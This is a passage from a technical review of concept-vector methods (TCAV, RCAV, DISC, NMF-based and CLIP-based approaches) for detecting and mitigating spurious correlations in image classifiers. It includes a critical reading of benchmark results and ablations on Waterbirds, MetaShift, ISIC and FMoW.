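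A concept's vectors in different layers may not be equivalent. One test is to add the concept's vector at one layer, let the network process the result up to a later layer, and compare the outcome with that of adding the later layer's own vector there. The difference, called the consistency error, would be zero if the vectors had the same effect. For "striped" in a ResNet-50, the error was smaller than for random vectors but well above zero, even when the later vector was adjusted to make the error as small as possible.

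The choice of layer can change the conclusion of a TCAV test. On Elements, the score for "cross" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the vectors were more than 93% accurate at every layer. Layers usually agreed, however. Nicolson and colleagues scored their agreement from 0 (an even split) to 1 (all on the same side of the score for random vectors), and the average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet photographs. They recommend testing several layers. This is difficult with DISC, because its score is defined only at the embedding.

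Vectors can also mix related concepts, which Nicolson and colleagues call *entanglement*. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. Colour and shape were independent in the first, only triangles could be red in the second, and red and triangles always occurred together in the third. The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" vectors rose with each version, until it was almost as high as that between two vectors for the same concept. The researchers suggest making a table of the similarities between all the vectors and checking it for unexpected pairs.

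In the version of the dataset where only triangles could be red, "red" also got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". But the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on colour. Even vectors that look unrelated can be negatively entangled. Each element in this dataset has only one colour, so the "red" vector also came to represent "not blue" and "not green".

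The third effect is that a concept vector can depend on where the concept appears in the example images. If the stripes are always on the left, the vector can represent "stripes on the left". To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues arrange the vector as a grid matching the positions in the image and plot its length at each position. Position should matter less for DISC, whose embedding has no such grid, although a network can still encode some positional information in the averaged features.

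In Nicolson and colleagues' case study of melanoma, the results depended heavily on the choice of negatives. Vectors for medical concepts such as irregular blood vessels were only 50 to 65% accurate with random negatives. Accuracy rose to 60 to 75% when the negatives were lesions without the feature, but the vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then often became the most similar pairs. The researchers suspect that this happened because both concepts had the same negatives. If so, both vectors may have mostly represented the presence of visible blood vessels. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores.

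### Non-linear alternatives

Some of the errors arise because TCAV treats the network as linear near each image. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replaced the gradient with a step of fixed size. Their method, RCAV, adds the vector to the activations, usually multiplied by 10, and records the change in the class's probability:

s(x) = p_k(a + αv) − p_k(a)

Here p_k is the probability of class k and α is the step size. One test of RCAV used a network trained on tissue slides in which the cancerous images had extra contrast. Changing each test image's contrast by 3% gave a measure of the true effect. RCAV ranked 92% of image pairs in the correct order of sensitivity, compared with 45% for TCAV's gradient. On clothing images with planted textures, the figures were 64% and 53%.

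Pfau and colleagues also replaced TCAV's significance test. Their test shuffles the labels of the concept images, trains vectors on the shuffled sets, and keeps a concept only if its score is more extreme than nearly all the scores from those vectors. On concepts that seemed irrelevant, such as colour for aprons, this reduced false positives from 100% to 0%. The comparison covered only two classes, and they judged relevance by intuition.

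RCAV still depends on a linear vector, so any error in the vector's direction affects its results. Using RCAV at DISC's embedding would also change little, because the logit is linear there and a large step changes it by the gradient multiplied by the step size. Only the conversion to probabilities is non-linear. Concept Gradients, a method by Bai and colleagues, replaces the linear concept classifier with a non-linear function. The concept's direction can then vary from image to image, but DISC's formula needs one vector for the whole dataset.

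### DISC's concept images

Wu and colleagues chose synthetic images partly because real photographs of trees often had people in them. They argue that image generators learn from much larger collections, which makes severe biases less likely for simple concepts. They support this with a visual comparison but don't count how many generated tree images include people, and they report no accuracy or alignment figures for their vectors. They also note that a CAV needs few images, so one could filter out the bad ones.

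Better example images cannot remove an association that the network has learned. If nearly every bed in the training photographs has a cat on it, the network may represent beds and cats in similar ways, and even pictures of empty beds could give a vector that partly represents cats. The Elements experiment does not show how serious this problem is for DISC. The experiment's example images seem to follow the same rules as its training images, so the entanglement could have come from either.

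Some of DISC's random negatives will show the concept by accident. For example, the concept bank has separate entries for "bedrooms", "bedclothes" and "headboard", so if the draws are even, about two of the 150 negatives for "bed" will come from them. A more serious weakness is that most random negatives are too easy to distinguish from the concept. A vector for greenery in general is enough to tell trees from microwaves and staircases. Wu and colleagues suggest that future work use similar-looking things, such as grass and flowers, as negatives for "tree". That should make the vector more specific, though the melanoma study suggests that new negatives can also change what a vector means.

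The generated pictures can look very different from the photographs that DISC analyses. For the skin-lesion task, a vector learned from generated pictures of dotted things has to detect dots in close-ups of skin. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which vectors for the same concept had low cosine similarity when they were learned from different image collections. A "dotted" vector could therefore be highly accurate on the generated pictures but detect dots on skin poorly.

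## Comparing top-ranked concepts with known dataset biases

An imperfect concept vector can still be good enough for ranking concepts if the top-ranked ones match the dataset's real biases. Wu and colleagues checked for this match on ISIC, MetaShift and Waterbirds, whose biases are already known. These checks test DISC's own score, unlike the experiments with planted cues.

### Matching textures to skin-lesion artefacts

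On ISIC, Wu and colleagues added up each concept's sensitivity over all epochs of DISC training. The three highest totals were "dotted" (0.056), "stripes" (0.032) and "stained" (0.030). The candidate concepts included only colours and textures, so the researchers matched each of these textures to an artefact it resembles: "dotted" to gel bubbles, "stripes" to rulers and "stained" to ink.

To show that these artefacts are spurious cues, they measured how strongly each one goes with the diagnosis. They used Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories:

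V = √( χ² / (n · min(r − 1, c − 1)) )

Here n is the number of images, and r and c are the numbers of categories. With two diagnoses and an artefact that is either present or absent, the minimum is 1. The χ² statistic compares the actual number of images in each combination of artefact and diagnosis with the number expected if the two were unrelated. It is the sum, over all combinations, of the squared difference divided by the expected number.

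Suppose 35 of 50 images of malignant lesions contain a ruler, but only 15 of 50 images of benign ones do. If rulers and diagnosis were unrelated, we would expect 25 images in each of the four combinations. Each actual count differs from 25 by 10, so χ² is 4 × 10² / 25 = 16 and V is √(16 / 100) = 0.4. A V of 0 means no association, and a V of 1 means that the diagnosis can always be predicted from whether the artefact is present.

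The real values of V were 0.411 for rulers, 0.215 for ink and 0.184 for gel bubbles. DISC ranks "dotted" first, although its match, gel bubbles, has the weakest link of the three. This may not be an error, because V measures the overall strength of the link, while concept sensitivity measures how much a concept's influence on a class varies between environments. For the same reason, a high V does little to confirm a high sensitivity. Wu and colleagues give V for only three of the seven artefacts, which they describe as among the most spurious, so readers cannot check whether DISC missed a stronger one.

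Matching by resemblance is a bigger problem, because almost any result could have counted as a match. "Fibrous" looks like hair, "blackness" like dark corners and "polka dots" like coloured patches, and all three were in the categories that DISC used. So was "bubbly", which seems a better match for gel bubbles than "dotted", although DISC's automatic filter may have dropped it. Dermatologists also treat irregular dots and streaks inside a lesion as signs of melanoma. "Dotted" and "stripes" could therefore describe the disease rather than the equipment, in which case DISC would have ranked causal features at the top. Bissoto and colleagues' hand-made artefact labels could be used to check whether the images that extend far along the "dotted" vector contain gel bubbles.

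### Removing the known cues from the concept bank

MetaShift and Waterbirds allow a cleaner comparison because the concept bank has entries for the known cues. Wu and colleagues ran DISC with the full list of candidate concepts for each dataset, then again without the concepts that correspond to the bias.

| Dataset and class | Concepts deleted | Top three before | Top three after | Worst-group accuracy lost |
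|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, cat | sofa, bed | wrinkle, bed, curtain | fireplace, bedrooms, paisley | 0.2 points |
| Waterbirds, landbird | bamboo, forest | bamboo, forests, flowerpot | canopy, ground, plant | 0.9 points |

The Waterbirds list is impressive at first sight. Sagawa and colleagues pasted the landbirds onto bamboo and broadleaf forest, and the list includes both "bamboo" and "forest". Before filtering, there were 85 candidate colours, textures and nature concepts, and three drawn at random from these would include both only about once in 1,200 draws.

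On MetaShift, the ranking includes "bed" but not "sofa", although 231 of the 611 training images of cats include a sofa. If the clusters match the true groups, as they seem to on this dataset, sofas vary between environments as much as beds do and should score about as high. "Wrinkle" may come from crumpled bedclothes, which would make it a second sign of the same bias as "bed".

After the deletions, related concepts replaced the deleted ones at the top of the ranking. Wu and colleagues explain that a forest and a canopy share attributes such as leaves and greenness, so their vectors are similar and one can substitute for the other. This is plausible, and it is useful to anyone whose concept bank lacks the exact cue. But the test was easy, because "bedrooms" is almost a synonym for the deleted "bed", and the bank still had "bedclothes", "headboard" and "pillow". A harder test would delete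 every concept related to beds.

The table also shows a change that Wu and colleagues do not discuss. "Wrinkle" and "curtain" had both been in the top three, but neither appears in the new list after "bed" and "sofa" were deleted from the bank. Both were still in the bank, so they would have stayed in the list if the scores were stable. "Flowerpot" likewise disappears from the Waterbirds list. One possible reason is that DISC mixes different concept images into the training data once "bed" is gone, which changes training and therefore the totals. Chance differences between runs could also explain the change. Either way, it is safest to read a DISC ranking as evidence of a theme, such as indoor furnishings or vegetation, rather than of specific concepts.

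The small losses in accuracy fit this reading, since a substitute from the same theme seems to work about as well. The 0.2-point loss on MetaShift is much smaller than the 1.4-point spread between repeated runs of DISC.

### Which mistakes the candidates allowed

A ranking can fail by missing the spurious cue or by putting a causal feature above it. The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the cue wasn't missed, but no evidence against the second failure, because none of the candidate concepts was a part of the bird. The ISIC candidates were also limited, since only the colours and textures could have described the lesion itself.

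MetaShift is the stronger test because DISC had all six categories to choose from. About 15 of the 224 concepts are cats, dogs or their body parts, such as "ear", "paw" and "nose". None of them reached the top three for cats. This is encouraging because the cat-and-bed calculations showed that a causal feature can outscore a spurious one. However, three concepts drawn at random would avoid all 15 about 80% of the time, so their absence proves little by itself. The positions of "cat" and "paw" in the full ranking would be much more informative, since the score would be separating causal from spurious features if they were near the bottom, but not if they were fourth and fifth.

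The evidence for dogs is even weaker. Wu and colleagues' introductory diagram of DISC shows "bench" and "tree" as the spurious concepts. Benches are one of the known cues, but the diagram omits "bicycle", which was also in the concept bank. Bikes accompany 367 of the 512 training dogs.

### How the scores move during training

Wu and colleagues also tracked the sensitivity scores during training. On ISIC, the scores for "dotted", "stripes" and "stained" were relatively high early in DISC training and then fell almost to zero. With ordinary training, their average rose and stayed high. DISC also ended with a higher AUROC on the test images. On Waterbirds, the scores for the landbird concepts were also lower at the end of DISC training than at the start.

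The DISC paper concludes that the model has reached a "sweet spot" where spurious concepts no longer affect it. The curves are consistent with this but cannot establish it, partly because a closer fit to the training images can also lower the sensitivity score. DISC also uses the score to decide which images to add, so a fall shows that the intervention reduces the quantity it targets, but does not independently measure the model's reliance on spurious concepts. One could measure that reliance independently by adding a ruler to a test image and seeing how much the output changes.

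The curves of two networks are also hard to compare. If the concept vectors have a fixed length, doubling every number in the embeddings doubles each tendency score and quadruples the variance, even if the errors stay the same. Part of the gap between DISC and ordinary training could therefore come from a difference in the size of the embeddings.

### Ranking concepts by the classifier's mistakes

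A simpler method might give the same ranking as concept sensitivity. On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues compared DISC with conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), an earlier method by Abid and colleagues that finds which concepts one would have to add to or remove from a misclassified image to correct the prediction. Like DISC, CCE uses CAVs, but it doesn't use environments or a variance. Wu and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar results, which they attribute to the CAVs. If they are right, the comparison supports the use of CAVs more than the use of the variance.

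Vitry and colleagues developed the idea of learning from mistakes into a full ranking, without a concept bank. Their method, whose gradient step an earlier section described, finds its own concepts in an *audit set* of labelled images by *non-negative matrix factorisation*:

1. Take all the audit images that the classifier assigns to one class, such as "waterbird", and cut them into patches. For Waterbirds the patches were 50 pixels wide.
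2. Record the activations of every patch in a table A, with one row per patch.
3. Approximate A by a product U Wᵀ in which no number is negative. Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of every concept a patch contains.

Because the numbers cannot be negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, so each one tends to correspond to a visible part of the picture. A person can interpret a concept by looking at the patches that contain the most of it. Vitry and colleagues used ten concepts per class on Waterbirds.

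The method then examines two kinds of mistake for each class. A false negative for "waterbird" is a waterbird that the classifier calls a landbird, and a false positive is a landbird that it calls a waterbird. For every mistake, the method compares which concepts are active before the gradient step (in the activations a) and after it (in a′). Let I(a) be 1 if the concept is active and 0 if it is not. The bias score is

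S = ½ · ( average over false negatives of [I(a′) − I(a)] + average over false positives of [I(a) − I(a′)] )

Suppose "sea" is active in 10% of the missed waterbirds before the step and 90% after it. Among the landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, it is active in 80% before and 20% after. The proportion changes by 0.8 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, so the score is their average, 0.7. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept that scores above 0.55 as a bias.

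The score should stay low for causal features because a waterbird that the classifier misses still has a waterbird's shape. The correction doesn't need to add that shape, whereas the sea may be missing from the image. This neat use of the labels replaces DISC's assumption that causal features are stable across environments, but it shares a weakness with DISC. If the classifier missed the bird because reeds hide its body, the correction may well add the body, and a causal feature then gets a high score.

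### Tests of the mistake-based ranking

Vitry and colleagues tested their ranking more thoroughly than Wu and colleagues did, using Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of coloured handwritten digits. In CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue is gender. In all three datasets, 95% of the training images follow the bias.

Vitry and colleagues first checked whether the flagged concepts are active in the images that have the cue. They measured this with the absolute Matthews correlation coefficient, which equals Cramér's V for two binary variables. Wu and colleagues had correlated the artefact with the diagnosis, whereas Vitry and colleagues correlated the concept with the artefact, a link that DISC's validation on ISIC judged only by eye.

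On Waterbirds, the average correlation was 0.39 for flagged concepts and 0.15 for all other pairs of concept and bias. On CelebA, the averages were 0.16 and 0.12. Both differences were statistically significant, but the one on CelebA is tiny, and no concept there had a correlation above 0.4. The averages include only the pairs whose correlation was significant, which inflates all four somewhat.

They then removed the flagged concepts from each test image's activations, rescaled the activations to their original length, and ran the classifier on them. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten training runs. The digits in the audit set were coloured as in the training set, at random, or with a different assignment of colours to digits.

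| Dataset | Original model | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Digits, same colours | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Digits, random colours | 31.2% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Digits, different colours | 31.2% | 30.4% | 19.1% |

The 17.9-point gain on Waterbirds is strong evidence that the ranking found directions the classifier wrongly relies on, because removing random concepts did not help. Average accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%. The 10.4-point gain on CelebA is less certain because the results of random removals varied so much there, with a reported error of 17.9 points, that some probably did better than the targeted removals.

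A concept ranking can be correct even if removing the flagged concepts does not repair the classifier. On the digits, the flagged concepts correlated with colour, at 0.40 to 0.48 on average, but removing them never improved performance on the worst group. Vitry and colleagues suspect that colour and shape are so entangled in this network that removing one damages the other.

They also ran the method on classifiers trained with random colours, which had no bias to find. No concept scored above 0.7, so they conclude that the method does not detect biases that aren't there. This conclusion is a little generous, because their threshold is 0.55 and the method flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per model, depending on the audit set. These concepts had almost no correlation with colour, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%.

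The Waterbirds concepts are easy to recognise. An automatic labelling program described the main landbird concept with words such as "bamboo" and the main waterbird concept with "wave" and "sea". DISC had also ranked "bamboo" first for landbirds, and agreement between two different methods is better evidence than either list alone. Other concepts depended on the training run, with autumn leaves appearing in about half of the runs and coastlines in about a fifth.

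CelebA is more troubling because a common "bias" concept for the class "blond" consists of patches of blond hair, which the classifier is supposed to use. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the concept captures the length or shape of the hair, which would indicate gender. The improvement in the worst group gives this some support, but colour and length occur in the same patches, and the method cannot separate them.

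Vitry and colleagues acknowledge that small patches are poorly suited to a cue such as gender, which is spread over the whole face. The method also needs enough errors to analyse, and a classifier that gets nearly all of the audit images right produces few, although one can deliberately look for harder images. Removal without retraining also has limits. On Waterbirds, methods that retrain the model using bias labels reach 87 to 93% accuracy in the worst group, though with a larger network.

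### Separating the object from its context

A person can rule out "paw" as a suspected bias for the class "cat" because they know that cats have paws. Some newer methods are designed to get this kind of knowledge from a model trained on a huge number of captioned images. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses CLIP, which measures how well an image fits a text. It also trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks CLIP's internal activations into thousands of concepts and shows where each one is in the image.

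For each concept c and class y, they hide the concept and then hide everything else:

necessity = average of P(y | whole image) / P(y | image without c)

sufficiency = average of P(y | only c) / P(y | whole image)

Here P is the similarity between the image and the name of the class. Hiding a turtle's shell greatly lowers P for "sea turtle", so the shell has a high necessity, while hiding the beach makes little difference. The mean of the two numbers is the *alignment score*. Concepts with high scores are "target" concepts, and the rest are "context". A context concept counts as a bias if its strength in the images of that class is at least one standard deviation above the average.

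Choi and Lim tested the distinction between target and context, which DISC's validation on Waterbirds left out. They cut out 100 albatrosses and pasted them onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP is slightly biased, since the birds matched the word "albatross" better on the ocean (0.281) than in the forest (0.252). Even so, "seabird" had an alignment score of 1.05 on the ocean and 1.15 in the forest, while "ocean" and "forest" stayed between 0.83 and 0.88. The method therefore classed the bird as target and both backgrounds as context. The test covered only one class and one pair of backgrounds, but its candidate concepts did include the animal.

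They also compared the biases with known labels. For each class, they took the ten test images in which a supposed bias concept was strongest and counted how many had the known cue. On Waterbirds and CelebA, 100% did. On NICO++, a harder collection of objects in different contexts, 73 to 74% did, compared with 60 to 67% for the best earlier method. The concepts match the cues by this measure, but it does not penalize a method for wrongly flagging a part of the object.

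ConceptScope avoids Lin and colleagues' impossibility result because CLIP brings in information from outside the training data. However, CLIP is less suited to specialised fields. For medical images, Choi and Lim advise training the autoencoder on such images or replacing CLIP with a more suitable model. ConceptScope also lists a dataset's biases without examining a classifier, so finding that most turtles are on beaches does not establish that a given classifier uses the beach. To examine classifiers, Choi and Lim divided the ImageNet test photographs of each class by how strongly the target and bias concepts appear in them, and compared the accuracy of 34 models on these groups. Accuracy was lower when the bias concepts were weak, whether the target concepts were strong or weak. This is consistent with the models using the biases, although photographs without the usual context may also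 be harder for other reasons.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, train a second network to imitate the layers of a vision transformer using a dictionary of concepts. The second network's weights show how strongly one concept feeds into another. They call a concept spurious for a class if the model gives it a large weight but it seldom occurs with the class in three large photograph collections. If it has a large weight and often occurs with the class, they call it causal. The method identified graffiti as spurious for freight cars and bird feeders as spurious for hummingbirds, both of which earlier research had also found. However, a bed would count as causal for cats if the model gave it a large weight and it appeared with most cats in all three collections.

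They also removed background concepts from a Waterbirds classifier, which raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%. Removing random concepts instead lowered it to 22%. This confirms that the background concepts matter to the classifier, but it does not test the automatic rule, because they used their knowledge of the bias to choose what to remove, comparing training images with water and land backgrounds.

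The most direct way to fill the gaps in DISC's concept bank for skin lesions is to generate concept names from the images. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) trained a vision-language model on unlabelled photographs of plants and animals to describe what distinguishes one image from others, then applied it to 29,967 ISIC images. Without any list of artefacts, the model produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". These are the coloured calibration patches that appear with benign lesions, for which the closest concept in DISC's bank was something like "polka dots".

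Xiang and colleagues compared the result with patch labels, so the match does not depend on resemblance. Of the images they flagged, 95.5% had a patch, and they found 83.4% of the images with patches. They then deleted the flagged images from the training set and retrained the last part of the classifier. Pasting a patch onto a correctly classified malignant lesion changed the prediction to "benign" 74.9% of the time before retraining and 59.9% afterwards. But they used the patch labels to choose which groups of descriptions to filter on. The experiment therefore shows that a model can generate a description of an unlisted artefact, but people who knew the answer still supplied the ranking that would single it out from the other descriptions.

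## Using the ranking to change the training data

DISC acts automatically on its ranking of suspected biases, though people can also read such a ranking and decide for themselves what to do. If "bed" has a high concept sensitivity for cats, DISC blends pictures of beds into photographs of dogs, so that beds become a less reliable sign of a cat. This also provides another test of the score. If blending in the top-ranked concepts produces a better classifier than blending in random ones, the ranking contains useful information, even if nobody can check every entry.

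### From scores to blended images

One could instead try to remove the beds from the cat photographs. Wu and colleagues decided against this because removing spurious features can add noise and make a model overfit, that is, fit its training images too closely. DISC adds the concept to the other classes instead. Each epoch has five steps:

1. Calculate every concept's sensitivity and dominant class for the current network.
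2. For each class, take the concepts that have it as their dominant class, and divide each one's sensitivity by their total. This turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Draw a batch of training photographs from all the other classes. For each photograph, draw a concept with these probabilities and pick one of its images from the concept bank.
4. Blend each photograph with its concept image.
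5. Update the weights of the whole network on the blended images.

In symbols, the probability of drawing concept i for class y is

P_i = S_i / Σ S_j, summing over all concepts j with dominant class y

and the blended image is

x′ = λx + (1 − λ)x_c

Here S_i is the sensitivity of concept i, x is the photograph, x_c is the concept image and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula comes from mixup, which blends two training images and normally blends their labels in the same proportion, but DISC keeps the photograph's label. It draws λ from a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at 0.5. About one time in six, λ is below 0.25, so the bed image makes up more than three-quarters of a blend that is still labelled "dog".

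Suppose there are only three concepts, with these invented scores:

| Concept | Dominant class | Sensitivity | Sampling probability | Blended into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | Cat | 0.06 | 75% | Dogs |
| Curtain | Cat | 0.02 | 25% | Dogs |
| Bench | Dog | 0.01 | 100% | Cats |

In a batch of 16 dog photographs, DISC blends about 12 with pictures of beds and 4 with pictures of curtains. If λ is 0.6 for a photograph blended with a bed, a pixel with a brightness of 200 in the dog photograph and 100 in the bed picture becomes 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 100 = 160. If the classifier mistakes the blended dog for a cat, the correction weakens the link between beds and cats. MetaShift has no training photographs of dogs on beds, so blending supplies the missing combination. DISC then recalculates the scores. If "bed" has fallen to 0.02 and "curtain" has stayed the same, DISC blends each into half of the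 dog photographs in the next epoch.

DISC turns sensitivity scores into probabilities separately for each class, so the scores affect which concept images it uses but not how much it blends. Cats get as much blending as dogs, even though "bench" has only a sixth of the sensitivity of "bed". In the published pseudocode, every training photograph gets a concept image, so blending continues at full strength even after the scores have fallen almost to zero, as they did on ISIC.

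Low-scoring concepts also matter if there are many of them. If "bed" scored 0.06 and a hundred other cat concepts scored 0.001 each, beds would make up only 38% of the draws.

The generated beds appear only with dogs, so blending could also teach the classifier that a semi-transparent bed means "dog". *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) mentions an earlier method that trains on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards, to avoid learning artefacts from mixing the two. DISC instead combines them in the same picture.

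Recalculating the scores would not correct such an overshoot, because DISC computes them on the original photographs. A classifier that treated beds as evidence of dogs would make larger errors on photographs of cats on beds. That would tend to raise the sensitivity of "bed", and DISC would blend even more beds into the dog photographs.

### Results on four datasets

Wu and colleagues compared DISC with twelve other training methods, running each three times. The table gives the mean and spread for the most informative methods, using AUROC for ISIC and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets.

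| Method | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1 ± 4.8% | 63.7 ± 1.9% | 32.3 ± 1.3% | 36.4 ± 0.7% |
| Ordinary training with augmentation | 65.7 ± 3.3% | 76.4 ± 2.0% | 35.7 ± 0.3% | 38.9 ± 1.5% |
| IRM | 64.7 ± 2.1% | 75.6 ± 3.1% | 30.0 ± 1.4% | 45.5 ± 3.6% |
| GroupDRO | 66.0 ± 3.8% | 90.6 ± 1.1% | 30.8 ± 0.8% | 36.4 ± 0.9% |
| JTT | 64.6 ± 2.3% | 86.7 ± 1.5% | 33.4 ± 0.9% | 33.8 ± 0.0% |
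| LISA | 59.8 ± 2.3% | 88.5 ± 0.8% | 35.5 ± 0.7% | 38.0 ± 1.3% |
| DISC | 73.5 ± 1.4% | 88.7 ± 0.4% | 36.1 ± 1.8% | 55.1 ± 2.3% |

Augmentation means training on randomly altered versions of the photographs. GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever labelled group currently has the highest loss. JTT ("just train twice") trains one classifier, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. LISA blends training images with each other, not with concept images.

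On MetaShift, DISC's worst-group accuracy is 7.5 points higher than that of GroupDRO, the best baseline. The gap is larger than either method's spread across runs, but every run used the same 460 test photographs, so the spread doesn't include variation from the choice of photographs. The gap amounts to 15 to 19 photographs, depending on whether the worse group is the cats or the dogs. DISC's average accuracy was 75.5%, the same as ordinary training with augmentation, so it made about as many mistakes in total but divided them more evenly between cats and dogs.

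On Waterbirds, DISC is 1.9 points below GroupDRO. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the concept images do not exactly match the backgrounds in the dataset. They also gave extra weight to the minority groups to make the results more stable, so this DISC run used group labels. Upweighting alone raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 76.2%, so part of DISC's gain over ordinary training may come from the upweighting rather than the concepts.

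The groups in FMoW, the satellite dataset, are five regions of the world. Europe has 34,816 training images, while Africa and Oceania have about 1,600 each. Nobody has labelled the spurious features. DISC leads augmentation by only 0.4 points in worst-group accuracy, well within DISC's own spread. In Wu and colleagues' own results, augmentation has the higher average accuracy, 55.5% against 53.9%, although they describe DISC as the best method on FMoW in both average and worst-group accuracy.

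DISC scored 55.1% on ISIC, where the test reverses the training correlations and all twelve baselines scored below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that used neither the artefacts nor the lesions would also score 50%, so most of the rise from 36.4% to 55.1% could come from unlearning the artefacts, and only the last five points require the model to have learned something correct about lesions.

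Wu and colleagues do not report testing the DISC model on ordinary lesion photographs, which would show how much it had learned. Bissoto and colleagues did run this test on one of their networks.

Baselines such as IRM were also at a disadvantage on ISIC. They need ready-made environments, and Wu and colleagues divided the data only by whether hair was visible, which is one of the seven artefacts. DISC made its own divisions, so its 9.6-point lead over IRM may partly reflect the poor divisions IRM was given.

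### How much comes from the ranking

To find out which parts of DISC matter, Wu and colleagues tested three reduced versions. One blends in random concept images. Another calculates the sensitivity scores once, on an ordinary classifier, and keeps them fixed. The third uses the scores to weight images instead of blending them. The table compares all three versions with ordinary training.

| Version | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | ISIC |
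|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1% | 63.7% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Ordinary training with augmentation | 65.7% | 76.4% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Random concept images | 64.5% | 85.9% | 32.1% | 49.3% |
| Fixed scores | 68.3% | 86.5% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Reweighting, no blending | 62.5% | 81.4% | 32.0% | 35.9% |
| Full DISC | 72.6% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 55.1% |

The MetaShift figure for full DISC is 72.6% in this table but 73.5% in the main results. The difference is smaller than the spread between runs, and the figures for the other datasets match. Wu and colleagues give no spreads for the reduced versions, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

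Choosing concept images by the ranking rather than at random adds 8.1 points on MetaShift, 5.8 on ISIC, 4.0 on FMoW and 2.8 on Waterbirds. This gain on all four datasets is the best evidence that the scores are informative. But on ISIC and Waterbirds, most of DISC's advantage over ordinary training does not depend on the ranking. Training with random concept images improves on ordinary training by 12.9 points on ISIC and 22.2 on Waterbirds. If the random version used the same upweighting as full DISC, though, blending probably accounts for only about 10 of the 22.2 points.

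The ranking helps most clearly on MetaShift, since blending in random concept images improves on ordinary training by only 2.4 points there. Even that gain may come from data augmentation instead of blending. The commands that Wu and colleagues released for MetaShift turn augmentation on for DISC and off for ordinary training, so augmented training is the fairer baseline. Compared with augmented training, blending in random concept images lowers worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points on MetaShift and 3.6 on FMoW. On FMoW, the ranking may therefore do little more than undo the harm from blending in unsuitable images.

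A random draw can be especially harmful on MetaShift because about 15 of the 224 concepts are cats, dogs or their body parts. If each concept were equally likely to be drawn and the filter removed none of these, about 7% of the blended images would contain one, and some photographs labeled "cat" would have a dog in them. Part of the ranking's advantage could come simply from drawing such concepts less often.

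The comparison with random images also doesn't show whether the variance makes the ranking useful. DISC uses the sum of a concept's tendency scores to determine its dominant class, and their variance to determine how often to draw it. Wu and colleagues describe the random version as discarding the sensitivity. If it also ignores the dominant class, it puts beds into cat photographs as often as into dog photographs, and some of DISC's advantage could come from adding concepts to the right class. A better control would keep the dominant classes and draw evenly from each class's concepts. Another would draw concepts by their average tendency score, or by how strongly they correlate with the class.

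Wu and colleagues also applied DISC to CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with distortions such as noise and blur. It beat ordinary training by an average of 13.1 points across four kinds of distortion. Noise isn't tied to any one class in the training data, so this gain probably comes from blending acting as general augmentation.

### Fixed scores and reweighting

The version with fixed scores is especially relevant to using concept sensitivity to inspect a finished classifier, because it uses the same ranking an inspector would see. It beat random concept images by 3.8 points on MetaShift and 0.6 on Waterbirds, but did worse by 0.3 points on FMoW and 2.2 on ISIC. A single ranking therefore clearly helped on only one of the four datasets, MetaShift.

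Wu and colleagues found that using fixed scores on FMoW and ISIC removed the top concepts' spurious correlations but could strengthen others. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same problem, which researchers call "whack-a-mole" behaviour. In its example, a model must tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, indicate the label. Correcting for one cue can make the model depend more on the other. DISC can respond to such changes by recalculating the scores.

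Fixed scores may also do poorly because the ordinary classifier has already fitted much of its training data, which can lower the score of a concept it relies on heavily. But the ISIC scores stayed high throughout ordinary training, so this cannot be the whole explanation for ISIC.

The reweighting version did no better than ordinary training on three of the datasets, apart from a gain of 0.4 points on MetaShift. Wu and colleagues conclude that blending is a key part of DISC. But they tested a weak form of reweighting, in which image x of class y has the weight

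w = exp( − Σ P_i · max(0, cos(z, v_i)) )

where z is the image's embedding, v_i is the concept activation vector and P_i is the sampling probability for that class. The cosine cannot exceed 1 and the probabilities add up to 1, so every weight is between 0.37 and 1. At most, one image can count 2.7 times as much as another. On Waterbirds, there are 19 times as many training waterbirds on water as on land, so these weights could not come close to balancing the groups.

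On MetaShift, no set of weights could help much, because every training image of a cat includes a sofa or a bed and no training image of a dog does. Reweighting can make cats on sofas count for more than cats on beds, but it can't add the missing images of dogs with sofas or beds.

### Later results on the same benchmarks

DISC's results date from 2023, and newer methods have since overtaken them on both Waterbirds and MetaShift. Some of these methods also generate images or look for concepts:

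- SAGE, by Luo and colleagues, clusters the training images of each class and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to generate more images like those in the rare clusters. It then retrains the last layer of the classifier on a balanced synthetic set.
- CoBalT, by Arefin and colleagues, divides images into regions, groups similar regions into concepts without naming them, and draws training images so that the classes are more balanced within each concept.
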